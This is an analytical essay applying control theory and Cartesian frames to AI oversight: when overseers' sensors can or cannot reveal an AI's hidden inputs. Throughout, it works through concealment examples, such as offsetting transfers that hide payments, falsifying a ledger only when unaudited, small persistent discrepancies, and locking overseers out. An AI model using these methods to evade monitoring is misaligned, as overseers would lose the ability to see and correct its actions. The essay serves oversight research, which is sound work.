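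The rule compares two sets of actuators only when one includes the other, so it does not rank the three single actuators in the table. Of these, the one with the least influence lets the AI hide the most. An input at the bill can cancel the storage charges just before the overseers would see them, whereas a change to the delivery must pass through the stock to reach the bill, and the AI cannot mask it on the way. Niederwieser (2024), in *Unknown Input Observer Design for Linear Time-Invariant Multivariable Systems*, shows that this is typical of systems with one hidden input and one sensor. Such a system is strongly observable only if its state is observable from the sensor in the ordinary sense and the input must pass through all n state variables before it reaches the sensor. Overseers of these simple systems therefore benefit when the AI acts further from the sensor.

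V* doesn't capture every kind of harm, as the last two rows of the table show. If the AI can change only the bill, the overseers can learn the stock and the delivery from a single inspection of the warehouse, and that knowledge stays correct. If the AI can also change the delivery, their knowledge goes out of date, and the bill may not reflect the change. V* is the same in both cases because it concerns a starting state that the overseers don't know. If they do know the starting state, whether they can keep track of later changes depends on whether they can recover the hidden inputs.

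### At least as many sensors as hidden inputs

A system is left invertible if the starting state and the readings together determine the inputs uniquely. Marro and colleagues express this condition with a second subspace, S*, which contains the states that the AI can reach from zero while every reading before the last one is zero. The system is left invertible exactly when V* and S* share only the zero state. If they share a non-zero state, the AI can reach that state and continue from it while every reading stays at zero.

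Left invertibility requires at least as many sensors as independent hidden inputs. Suppose the AI has m independent hidden inputs, the overseers have p sensors, and the system has n state variables that all start at zero. Over N steps, the AI chooses mN numbers. Its actions leave no trace in the readings if they keep all p readings at zero in steps 1 to N − 1 and return all n state variables to zero at step N, which amounts to p(N − 1) + n linear conditions. If m is greater than p, then for large enough N the AI has more numbers to choose than conditions to meet, so some non-zero sequence of actions keeps every reading at zero, both during those steps and afterwards.

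In the account with hidden transfers, m is 2, p is 1 and n is 2, and two months are enough for the AI to move money without changing the balance. In the first month, it raises the standing payment by 100. In the second, it cancels the payment and withdraws 100, which offsets the 100 that arrives that month.

If an AI can falsify a reading, that counts as another hidden input, one that acts on the sensor instead of the state. Even with enough sensors, overseers may be unable to recover the hidden inputs. In a network, the inputs must also be able to reach different sensors by paths that do not meet. *Deadbeat unknown-input state estimation and input reconstruction for linear discrete-time systems* (Ansari and Bernstein, 2019) gives an example of a system with three sensors and two hidden inputs where the inputs cannot be recovered from the readings. Using the second input has exactly the same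 effect on the readings as using the first input one step later, so adding more sensors that respond in the same way would not help distinguish them.

The same minimum applies to strong observability. Overseers who know the state at every step also know Bu(k), because it equals x(k+1) − Ax(k), and if the hidden inputs are independent, this gives them u(k). Sensors that reveal the whole state therefore reveal every hidden action. Overseers with fewer sensors than the AI has independent hidden actuators know from the count alone that they cannot always recover the state.

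Ansari and Bernstein simulated two masses joined by springs and dampers, with a force on the first mass made up of a constant push, a sine wave and random variation. The estimator had no information about the force and received only the first mass's position and velocity, which gave it one more reading than there were unknown forces. It recovered the second mass's position and velocity exactly, with a delay of two time steps. The simulation had no sensor noise.

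### Hidden differences that fade, persist or grow

Failing the test for strong observability may matter a lot or very little, depending on how the hidden part of the state changes over time. If the system is left invertible, the AI can keep the readings at zero within V* only by applying one particular input at each step. The hidden state then changes at fixed rates, which control theorists call the invariant zeros of the system.

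A number λ is an invariant zero of a left-invertible system if a state x₀ and an input u₀, not both zero, satisfy

(λI − A)x₀ = Bu₀ and Cx₀ = 0.

If the state starts at x₀ and the AI applies the input λᵏu₀ at step k, the state is λᵏx₀ and every reading is zero. Setting the two equations side by side gives a matrix with n + m columns,

P(λ) = [[λI − A, −B], [C, 0]],

and the system is strongly observable exactly when P(λ) has rank n + m for every complex number λ. Niederwieser points out that with no hidden inputs this turns into a standard test for ordinary observability.

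In the account example, if the payment changes are recorded and only the transfers are hidden, P(λ) is a three-by-three matrix with determinant λ − 1, so the only invariant zero is 1. It corresponds to a hidden history with a standing payment of, say, 100 and a matching withdrawal of 100 every month. Because λ is 1, the hidden payment stays constant, and the overseers learn no more about it over time.

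Suppose instead that the contract behind the payment halves it every month. The determinant becomes λ − 0.5. Two accounts with the same balances may start with payments that differ by 100, but after seven months the payments differ by less than 1. This system is strongly detectable, which is a weaker property than strong observability. If the readings of a strongly detectable system stay at zero, its state tends to zero, so the overseers' ignorance of the starting state matters less over time. In discrete time, strong detectability requires every invariant zero to have an absolute value below 1.

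*Unknown Input Observer Design for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Tranninger, Niederwieser and colleagues, 2021) notes that detectability also requires at least as many independent measurements as unknown inputs. An AI with more hidden inputs than that can keep creating new differences as fast as the old ones fade.

Zeros with an absolute value above 1 make the hidden difference grow, but in one respect they are easier to deal with. Concealing a growing difference requires a growing input, so a bounded input must eventually fail to conceal it. Marro, Bernstein and Zattoni, in *Geometric Methods for Unknown-State, Unknown-Input Reconstruction in Discrete-Time Nonminimum-Phase Systems*, report that the errors of earlier least-squares methods diverged with such zeros. They give a procedure that recovers the state and the inputs with a delay, provided that the inputs are bounded and no zero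 has an absolute value of exactly 1.

For example, if the contract doubled the payment each month, two payments that started 100 apart would be 12,800 apart after seven months. The hidden transfers in the two accounts would then have to differ by 12,800 to give the same balances. If the bank allowed no transfer above 5,000 in either direction, the transfers could differ by at most 10,000, so an observer could tell the accounts apart by their balances. With the original contract, where λ is 1, a transfer of 100 a month conceals the difference indefinitely, and no such limit helps. A small, persistent discrepancy is therefore the hardest kind to find by waiting.

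Ansari and Bernstein consider it unusual for a system with one input and one sensor to have no invariant zeros. Systems with more sensors than inputs usually have none. For example, four sensors can be paired in six ways, and each pair forms a smaller system with the same two inputs. The whole system has a zero only if all six smaller systems share it. Besides providing redundancy, sensors beyond the minimum therefore make invariant zeros less likely.

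### Inferring only a target

By the theorem of Basile and Marro, overseers know the state up to a vector in V*. If they care only about a target Fx, and not the whole state, they can determine it even when V* is non-zero, as long as F sends every vector in V* to zero. In the warehouse with a hidden actuator at the stock, V* contains only changes to the delivery. The overseers can still infer the stock, which equals the weekly increase in the bill, but they cannot tell how much of it was delivered and how much the AI added or removed.

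Overseers may also be content to learn the target eventually. An algorithm that estimates only a target is called a functional observer, and it is strong if its estimate converges for every starting state and hidden input. Hautus had shown earlier that a strong functional observer exists exactly when a certain matrix equation can be solved. In *On the existence of strong functional observer*, Di Loreto and Ébérard (2025) replaced this with conditions that engineers can check directly from the system's matrices.

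Their first result is easiest to understand by imagining an extra sensor that reads the target directly, which adds rows to P(λ). Zero readings from the existing sensors imply that the target tends to zero only if the extra rows do not raise the matrix's highest rank or remove any invariant zero whose associated behavior does not fade. This means the extra sensor must not reveal any lasting behavior that the existing sensors miss. For the warehouse with a hidden actuator at the stock, a sensor on the stock meets both conditions. A sensor on the delivery would remove the zero at 1, so overseers cannot infer the delivery without that sensor.

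The target may include the AI's inputs, which matters to overseers who want to know what the AI did as well as the results. But readings of exactly zero are an idealized case, and Di Loreto and Ébérard show that readings that only approach zero can be misleading. In one of their examples, the target is the hidden input. If the reading is exactly zero, the input must die away. But a reading of sin(t²)/t, which also approaches zero, comes from an input that never settles down. The reading oscillates faster and faster as it shrinks, and the input has to produce these increasingly rapid changes.

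Ruling this out requires a further condition on the subspaces. Without it, an observer can give overseers only a smoothed version of the target, which they would have to differentiate to obtain the target. Together, the two sets of conditions determine whether a strong functional observer exists for any linear system of this kind with constant matrices. Di Loreto and Ébérard leave for future work how to design the observer and the smallest number of variables it needs.

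### Noise, and knowledge of how the AI behaves

The analysis so far assumes perfect sensors and an AI that might do anything. Imperfect sensors leave overseers worse off than V* suggests, but limits on what the AI might do can leave them much better off.

Even in a strongly observable system like this account, hidden inputs make sensor noise more damaging because they stop the overseers from averaging it out. Suppose again that each balance may be wrong by up to 50 in either direction. If the AI's changes are recorded and it makes none for a year, the overseers can divide the year's total increase by twelve to estimate the monthly payment to within about 8. If the changes are hidden, the payment may be different every month, so only the balances just before and after a payment carry information about it. The overseers' estimate of each payment can then be off by up to 100, however many years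 of statements they have. Their estimate of each change the AI made uses three balances and can be off by up to 200.

The method can still be useful outside simulations. Niederwieser used an observer of this type to estimate the temperature profile along an aluminium rod in a laboratory while heat flows unknown to the observer acted on the rod. However, his observers need a bound on the unknown inputs.

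A bound is one example of prior knowledge about the source of the inputs. An engineer might go further and treat the hidden inputs as random disturbances with an average of zero, as the Kalman filter does. This is often reasonable for wind or friction, but Ansari and Bernstein warn that the estimates may be biased if the unknown input is not of this kind. In the account example, if the standing payment is 100 and the AI withdraws 100 every month, the balance stays constant. Overseers who treat the AI's transfers as random noise will conclude that the payment is close to zero, an error of about 100, and will grow more confident with each new statement.

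With more specific knowledge, overseers can make an inference that V* rules out. Suppose they have a log showing that the payment did not change this year, and they know that the AI makes at most one transfer a year. If the balance rises by 100 in each of eleven months and falls by 900 in the other, they can infer that the payment is 100 and the AI withdrew 1,000 once. A payment of −900 and eleven deposits of 1,000 would produce the same balances, but would require more than one transfer. This knowledge does not change the dimension of V*, because the definition of V* allows any sequence of inputs.

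Such knowledge is more reliable when it comes from a limit the bank enforces, which holds whatever the AI intends, than from a habit observed in the AI's past behavior, which the AI could abandon. The AI also can't deliberately keep the balance level unless it knows the payment it is offsetting. Marro and colleagues note that the inputs that keep a state inside V* can always be given by a feedback rule, which computes each input from the current state. An AI that knows neither the state nor enough of its history to work it out could follow such a rule only by luck.

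## Can one party both control and observe the same fact?

In the linear models, the overseers only watch. Real overseers also order audits, refuse permissions and shut systems down, so a fact they want to observe may depend on what they do. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, proved that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, where to "observe" a fact means being able to make one's choice depend on it. The theorem concerns two abilities of a single party, so it differs from the worry about AI, which is that one party's influence will make it harder for another party to observe.

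### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame is a matrix in which each row is an option for an agent, each column is an option for its environment, and each entry is the possible world that results from that pair of options. Formally, it is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a world a·e. The environment includes everything outside the agent, so a column may represent the weather or another party's decision. A later paper, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), presents the matrix to philosophers as a generalization of the tables used in decision theory.

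In Garrabrant's main example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and the environment decides whether it rains:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that must decide without knowing the weather can choose from only the first two rows, while one that can look outside first can choose from all four.

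A fact is a set S of worlds, namely those in which it is true. The agent's abilities are defined by the rows:

- It can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can do both.
- It observes S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". In every column, this option must give the same world as a₀ if its own result lies in S, and the same world as a₁ if it doesn't.

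With only two rows, "always carry" (a₀) and "never carry" (a₁), the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but doesn't observe the rain. To observe the rain, it would need the third row, carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains. With all four rows, it observes the rain and still controls the umbrella. It also gains control over whether its umbrella matches the weather, since the third row ensures a match and the fourth prevents one. It cannot control the rain, because every row contains both a rainy world and a sunny one.

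Rohin Shah, who summarized the framework in the Alignment Newsletter, calls this test of observation very black-or-white. An agent with the first three rows can carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, which most people would take as proof that it can see the rain. It fails the test because it cannot carry an umbrella exactly when it doesn't rain.

### Why the two abilities exclude each other

The theorem relies on the lemma that if an agent observes S, every column of the matrix lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. This means nothing the agent does can affect whether S is true.

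Suppose some column e broke this rule, so that in that column one option a₀ gives a world outside S and another option a₁ gives a world inside S. Because the agent observes S, it has an option a that copies a₀ if S is true and a₁ if S is false. If a·e is in S, it must equal a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it must equal a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, since a would have to make S false exactly when S is true.

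Now suppose the agent controls S. One of its rows lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column contains a world in S and a world outside it. By the lemma, the agent doesn't observe S. This requires only that the environment have at least one option, because with no columns both definitions hold trivially.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, gives a second proof that makes the reason easier to see. An agent that observes S can act as two agents, one choosing what to do in the matrix columns where S is true and the other in the columns where S is false. The environment determines which of them acts. Neither can change whether S is true, so the two together cannot control S either.

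A related result covers agents that can ensure S but not prevent it. If an agent observes S and can ensure it, S is true in every world in the matrix, so observing S gives the agent no information.

The lemma doesn't work in reverse, because an agent may neither control nor observe a fact. In the two-row umbrella matrix, each column is entirely rainy or entirely sunny, so the agent doesn't control the rain, but it doesn't observe the rain either.

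### Overseers as the agent

The definitions, lemma and theorem are Garrabrant's, but the application to overseers is not. Here the rows are the overseers' options and the AI is part of their environment, so each column combines one of the AI's options with one state of everything else.

Suppose the overseers observe a fact that is true in some worlds in the matrix and false in others. By the lemma, the matrix has a column where the fact is true whatever the overseers do, and another where it is false whatever they do. The environment can ensure the fact by choosing the first of these columns and prevent it by choosing the other, so the environment controls the fact. Shah drew the same conclusion for agents in general, writing that an observable property must be "completely under the control of the environment", and added that this phrasing might not be Garrabrant's.

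An AI can therefore influence a fact that its overseers observe. In the umbrella matrix, "rain" can stand for the AI sending a delivery to the warehouse, and "umbrella" for the overseers calling in extra staff. The AI has complete control over whether the delivery goes out, and the overseers observe whether it does. They could no longer observe this, in Garrabrant's sense, if they could stop the delivery themselves, because the column in which the AI sends it would then contain worlds with and without a delivery.

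The environment that controls an observed fact can be something other than the AI. For example, overseers who observe the real weather learn about something that neither they nor the AI can affect. The result also doesn't imply that giving the AI control of a fact is enough to reveal it to the overseers. They still need options that respond to that fact.

The AI's influence conflicts with the overseers' influence. If the overseers have a row entirely inside S, the environment cannot have a column entirely outside S, because the row and column would meet in a world both inside and outside S. So the AI cannot prevent anything the overseers can ensure, and the two parties can never both control the same fact. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* describes this as a trade-off between what a frame can ensure and what its dual can prevent. This dual and the dual in Kalman's theorem both involve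 a transpose, but the frame's dual describes the same situation with the agent and environment exchanged, whereas Kalman's dual is a different system.

### How a new option for the AI can hide a fact

Giving the AI another option adds at least one column to the overseers' matrix. If the overseers' own options stay the same, this can reduce the set of facts they observe but never add to it. To observe S, they need options that respond correctly in every column, and any option that does so in the larger matrix also does so in the smaller one. Similarly, in linear systems, adding a hidden actuator never helps the overseers.

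For example, suppose an AI keeps a company's ledger. The overseers check the ledger on Monday and decide on Tuesday whether to order an audit, which reports errors but doesn't correct them. The fact in question is whether the ledger is accurate on Friday. At first the AI can either keep the ledger accurate all week or falsify it on Sunday. The last column adds a third option, in which the AI keeps the ledger accurate until Wednesday and then falsifies it only if there has been no audit.

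| Overseers' option | AI keeps it accurate | AI falsifies it on Sunday | New: AI falsifies it on Wednesday unless audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| always audit | audit, accurate | audit, false | audit, accurate |
| never audit | no audit, accurate | no audit, false | no audit, false |
| audit if false on Monday | no audit, accurate | audit, false | no audit, false |
| audit if accurate on Monday | audit, accurate | no audit, false | audit, accurate |

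Without the last column, the overseers observe whether the ledger is accurate on Friday, because they can tell from Monday's check. In the last column, the ledger's accuracy depends on whether they order an audit, so by the lemma they no longer observe it. They also can no longer carry out the policy "audit exactly if the ledger will be false on Friday", because in that column the AI falsifies the ledger exactly when they don't audit, so either choice violates the policy.

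The overseers can no longer observe the fact about Friday's ledger because the new option lets the AI make it depend on the overseers' own choice. The loss didn't come from the AI gaining control of the fact, since the AI already controlled it before it had that option. The overseers didn't gain control either, because the AI can still determine the fact by choosing either of the first two columns.

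An option can also hide a fact without making it depend on the overseers. If the AI could falsify the ledger on Wednesday whether or not there had been an audit, the new column would be false throughout, but Monday's check would give no warning. Other options hide nothing. If the AI could falsify a larger sum on Sunday, the overseers would respond as they do to the smaller one and would still observe whether the ledger was accurate on Friday.

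The overseers have two ways around the problem in the table. They can base the audit on whether the ledger is accurate on Monday, which they still observe, or they can make a later decision depend on Friday's ledger. Shah illustrates the role of time with a game of chess between Alice and Bob. Over the whole game, Alice doesn't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Once her first move counts as part of the environment, she does observe Bob's first move, because her remaining moves can all depend on it. Similarly, once Tuesday's decision is in the past, overseers who check the ledger on Friday can use the result to decide whether to publish the accounts.

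The rule about new columns has two limits. First, if the AI's new option comes with a new sensor, the overseers gain rows as well as columns and may end up observing more than before. Second, the rule ignores how likely the AI is to use an option, because the frame has no probabilities. An option the AI would almost never take therefore removes a fact as completely as one it takes every week, although the practical loss to the overseers may be very small. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work.

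### Responding to a fact and knowing it

A person who switches off a lamp controls whether it is on and can see that it is off. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the person knows the lamp's final state but doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's sense. To observe it, they would have to be able to follow the rule "leave the lamp on if it ends up off, and switch it off if it ends up on", which is impossible. Kalman's definition of observability is about knowing, so one party can pass his tests for both controllability and observability, as someone with both the actuator and the sensor of the bank account would.

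Being able to respond to a fact differs most from knowing it in extreme cases. An agent with only one option observes every fact, because making its choice depend on the fact would still mean taking that option. Overseers who could do nothing would therefore count as observing everything, even if blindfolded. An agent that could bring about any world it liked, whatever the environment did, would control every fact that could be either true or false and observe none of them, even if it knew everything.

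Garrabrant raised this objection and replied that the framework is about the choices an agent can make, so the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. A powerless agent passes the test trivially, while an all-powerful one could always make the fact it was supposed to respond to false. The reply is a fair defense of the definition, but it also narrows the theorem to a limit on what overseers can respond to, not on what they can know.

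Under this definition, a disaster can take away all of an agent's control without reducing what it observes. In another version of the umbrella example, Garrabrant adds a column where every row gives the same world, because a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent cannot prevent any fact that is true in that world or ensure any that is false there, so it no longer controls anything. But it still observes the rain, and also the meteor, because all its options agree in that column. An AI that could permanently lock out its overseers would add a column of the same kind, and they would control nothing but still observe every fact they did before. Anyone using Cartesian frames to assess oversight should therefore also check whether the AI can lock the overseers out, and what they can ensure if it doesn't.

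What an agent observes also depends on how much detail the worlds include. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, another post in the series, describes an AI that must say whether a number is prime and heats up when it works out the answer. If the worlds record only the number's type and whether the answer was right, the AI observes whether the number is prime. If they also record the heat, it doesn't, because it can't always answer correctly and stay as cool as it would if it answered without thinking. Similarly, if the ledger matrix recorded the hour that overseers spend on Monday's check, they would know as much as before but would no longer observe even Monday's ledger, because an audit that depends on the check takes an hour longer than one they order without looking.

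## Can the way an AI acts make the same sensors more or less informative?

An AI can change how much its overseers learn from the same sensors by using its existing actuators differently. This cannot happen in a linear system if the overseers know the system's matrices and log every input. But if the system is nonlinear, or the overseers do not yet know its coefficients, some actions may reveal information that others would leave hidden, even with a complete log.

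### Actions that tell states apart

Suppose an AI sells goods from a warehouse at a fixed price. The overseers log the number of items it sells each week, u(k), and read the balance of the account that receives the money, x₁(k). They do not know the price, x₂(k). The system is

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + x₂(k)u(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₂(k).

Control theorists call such a system bilinear because it multiplies a state variable by the input but is otherwise linear. If the AI sells nothing, the balance stays the same whatever the price, so the overseers never learn the price. If it sells ten items and the balance rises by 250, the price is 25. When readings are inexact, larger sales reveal the price more precisely. If each balance may be wrong by up to 50, the overseers can work out the price to within 10 from a sale of ten items and to within 0.10 from a sale of 1,000.

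Under Hermann and Krener's (1977) definition, a nonlinear system is observable if, for any two different states, some input makes the outputs differ, even if other inputs don't. The warehouse counts as observable, even though an AI that sells nothing keeps the price hidden. In linear systems, if one input tells two states apart, every input does, because overseers can subtract the effect of any known input. Hermann and Krener add that a system may have to travel a long way, or for a long time, before the outputs differ. Overseers who have shown that a nonlinear environment is observable therefore still need to check whether the AI's ordinary behavior reveals the environment's state.

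The mathematician Héctor Sussmann called an input universal if it distinguishes every pair of states that any input can distinguish, as *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024) recounts. In the warehouse, any sale is universal. If the warehouse sold two products with unknown prices, an AI that sold one of each every week would reveal only the sum of the prices. It would have to vary the proportions to reveal each price.

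A singular input, by contrast, makes the system unobservable for as long as it lasts. *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems* (2019) points out that a feedback rule designed only to stabilize a system may generate such inputs by accident. The paper considers bilinear systems with one input and one sensor that are observable at the target state. For almost all of them, almost any rule that stabilizes the system near the target also keeps it observable. This suggests that accidents are unlikely in these systems, but an AI that chose its inputs to hide something could still pick one of the exceptions.

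### Acting in order to learn

Sometimes the AI needs to act in an informative way. Suppose a room is one degree too warm and the AI has a dial that changes the temperature by one degree per unit. The AI considers it equally likely that turning the dial up heats or cools the room. It has two steps and tries to minimize the sum of the squared temperature errors after each step.

An AI that considers only the next step will leave the dial alone, because turning it by u raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1 + u². It does the same at the second step for the same reason, so it never learns which way the dial works, and its expected squared error over the two steps totals 2. If it instead turns the dial by 0.1 at the first step, the expected squared error for that step rises to 1.01, but the thermometer then shows which way the dial works. The AI can then remove the whole error at the second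 step, which keeps the total at 1.01.

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the theory of dual control for such problems in 1960, and Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse formally defined the dual effect in 1974. The room has a dual effect, unlike a linear system with known coefficients, because the AI does not know the direction of the dial and can learn it by turning the dial. The best plan may therefore include probing. Treating the dial's direction as a state variable makes the system bilinear, like the warehouse with the unknown price.

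Overseers who log the dial and read the same thermometer learn which way the dial changes the temperature when the AI does. With the cautious AI, neither the overseers nor the AI would have learned this.

Probing may conflict with the task. *An observability result related to active sensing* (Sontag, Biswas and Cowan, 2022) studies a model based on a weakly electric fish that keeps its position inside a moving refuge. The fish also makes rapid back-and-forth movements, and makes more of them in the dark. In the model, its sensor responds only to change. The reading is γ(x)z, where x is the position, z is the velocity and γ(x) is how steeply the stimulus varies at x. A motionless fish therefore gets a reading of zero wherever it is.

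The paper proves that some input can distinguish any two states exactly when γ is not periodic. It also shows that no feedback rule based only on these readings can make the fish settle at one chosen point, because a fish at rest in the wrong place gets the same reading as one at rest in the right place. Overseers whose only sensor detects change have a similar problem with an AI that keeps everything still.

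### Good regulation hides causes

Suppose indoor temperature equals outdoor temperature plus heating, T = O + H, and a thermostat adjusts the heating to keep T at 20 degrees. The heating adds 15 degrees when it is 5 outside, and 25 when it is −5. The heating varies while the indoor temperature stays constant, so the two are uncorrelated, although one causes the other. Someone who saw only the records of heating and indoor temperature might conclude that the heating does nothing and switch it off. Economists call this example Friedman's thermostat, and a post on Econlib traces it to Milton Friedman through the economist Nick Rowe.

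An outdoor thermometer doesn't solve the problem if the regulation is perfect. Because O + H is always 20, the formula

T = α(O + H) + 20(1 − α)

fits the records for every value of α. The true value is 1, but a value of 0, which would mean that neither the weather nor the heating matters, fits equally well.

Real regulators are imperfect, but Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, found much the same pattern in simulations. In the simplest, a controller's output and an outside disturbance add up to the variable that the controller holds steady, as heating and weather do here. Over a million time steps, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable, which it directly affected, and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it did not affect. More data does not restore the missing correlation. Part of the effect comes from the type of controller. Its output changes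 at a rate proportional to the error, and a bounded quantity has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change, so the correlation between the output and the variable stayed at zero even when the disturbance changed too fast for the controller to suppress.

Kennaway also tested whether measuring the disturbance would help. With a complete measurement, the sum of the output and the disturbance matches the controlled variable exactly. When a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation between the variable and the sum of the output and the measured part of the disturbance fell to 0.13. The controller had made the variable so steady that the unmeasured part was about seven times larger than the variable's fluctuations.

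Overseers can use this pattern to find a regulator they did not know about. If they disturb a variable in a way that should move it and it barely moves, something is probably counteracting the disturbance. Kennaway warns that the disturbance must be small and slow enough for the regulator to handle. If it overwhelms the regulator, the overseers see only how the system behaves under abnormal conditions.

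### How much an AI must know to reduce uncertainty

The thermostat conceals the effect of the heating, but it makes the temperature itself easier to know, since anyone who trusts the thermostat can predict the temperature without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far a controller can reduce uncertainty in this way. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If X is the state before the AI acts, X′ is the state afterwards and C is the action the AI chooses, the bound is

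H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_open is the most entropy the AI could remove by choosing an action without looking at the state. I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information, the number of bits the AI has gathered about the state and used to choose its action.

Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof of the bound in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Among the states that lead the AI to choose a particular action, it acts like a controller with no sensor, so it can remove at most ΔH_open of their entropy. Averaging over actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. ΔH_open has to be the maximum over all starting distributions, because the states that lead to a particular action can be distributed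 differently from the states as a whole.

For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the AI can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the AI can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's final position. If it looks first, it gathers 1 bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gathers about 0.53 bits and can remove only that much. If the AI instead had a button that always turned the switch off, it could remove the full bit without any information.

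The bound concerns information gathered by the AI, not by its overseers. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game" because each bit a controller gathers lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy, not because overseers lose what the AI gains. Overseers could use the bound to learn about the AI. If it has removed more entropy than it could have by acting without information, it must have gathered at least the difference.

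*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states that the bound applies to a single action. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports a later extension from entropy to more general convex costs. The bound does not limit influence in general. For example, an AI that moves a known balance from 1,000 to 500 removes no entropy and needs no sensor.

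The overseers may lose evidence of what happened. If the AI always leaves the switch off, overseers cannot tell from its final position where it started or whether the AI flipped it. Touchette and Lloyd show that this is a general feature of efficient control in systems where every action changes the entropy by the same amount. In such a system, a controller gets the full benefit of its information exactly when its action is statistically independent of the final state. A log of the AI's actions restores the evidence, because if the switch is off and the log records a flip, the switch must have been on before.

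### Different environments with the same log

That inference relies on knowing what a flip does. Overseers who don't know how the environment responds to the AI may be unable to find out even from a perfect log. Let x(k) be the deviation of a warehouse's stock from its target, with

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + w(k),

where w(k) is random noise. The coefficient a is the fraction of a deviation that would remain after a week without the AI, and b is the strength of the AI's input. The overseers record every x and u but know neither coefficient. If the AI follows the rule u(k) = −0.5x(k), the equation becomes

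x(k+1) = (a − 0.5b)x(k) + w(k).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the coefficient of x(k) is 0.5. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, it is also 0.5, so the same noise produces exactly the same states and inputs. The same is true of every other pair for which a − 0.5b = 0.5, although the environments may respond very differently if the overseers switch the AI off:

| a | b | What happens to a deviation without the AI |
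|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | halves each week, as it did with the AI |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | shrinks by 30% a week |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | shrinks by 10% a week |
| 1.5 | 2 | grows by 50% a week |

Overseers therefore cannot determine from the log, however long it is, whether they can safely switch off the AI.

*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) uses a system of this form to show how feedback can make coefficients impossible to estimate. It notes that knowing the AI's rule does not help, but knowing *a* would be enough to find *b*. Overseers might know *a* from records that predate the AI. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) likewise concludes that what engineers can identify under feedback depends on their prior knowledge and on which inputs they can vary.

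A more complicated rule may also separate the coefficients. If the AI responded a week late, with u(k) = −0.5x(k−1), the next state would depend on x(k) with weight a and on x(k−1) with weight −0.5b, and the overseers could estimate both. But they would have to know in advance that the environment does not respond to x(k−1). Gustavsson and colleagues stress that experimenters cannot check such an assumption from the same data.

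### Test signals and changes of rule

A more reliable remedy is to add a known random signal v(k) to the AI's input. The state then follows

x(k+1) = (a − 0.5b)x(k) + bv(k) + w(k),

so a test input of 1 raises the next state by 0.8 in one environment and by 0.4 in the other. A weak signal takes longer to give a clear answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a signal with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs about 10,000 weeks to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1. A signal ten times as strong needs about 100 weeks, but if b is 0.8, it raises the variance of the stock by 64%, compared with 0.64% for the weak signal.

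Overseers should choose the signal themselves, because variation the AI introduces may be correlated with the noise. Suppose the AI can forecast w(k) and adds −w(k)/b to its usual input. This cancels the noise in the state equation, so overseers who fit the equation to the log will estimate b as zero, as if the AI had no influence. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) handles a similar correlation, between feedback and noise, by using the injected signal as an instrument, which means counting only the changes in the input and output that go along with the signal. This method would also give the correct b in the forecasting example, unless the AI saw the signal in time to cancel it.

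The overseers can also change the AI's rule. If the AI switches to u(k) = −0.25x(k), the coefficient of x(k) becomes 0.7 in the environment with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, and 0.6 in the other. Lecture slides from Uppsala University's *Identification of Closed Loop Systems* (2005) show that two rules of this kind are enough to determine both a and b if and only if they respond with different strengths. Two rules may be too few when there are more inputs than outputs. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that, without a test signal, a general guarantee requires at least 1 + m/p rules for m inputs and p outputs, so an AI with six inputs and two outputs would need four.

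A known change in the actuators can replace a change in the rule. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) uses known variation in actuator strength over time to identify a network without a test signal.

According to the Uppsala slides, good control conflicts with good identification because control keeps variation small and identification requires a lot of it. Gustavsson and colleagues argue that experiments should be compared when they disturb the output equally, and on that basis feedback can improve the estimates. With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, the stock has a variance of about 5.3 if the AI does nothing. If the warehouse can tolerate no more than that, the overseers can't add a test signal. If the AI cancels the predictable part of each deviation, with u(k) = −1.125x(k), the variance falls to 1, and the overseers can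 add a test signal with a variance of about 6.7 before reaching the same limit.

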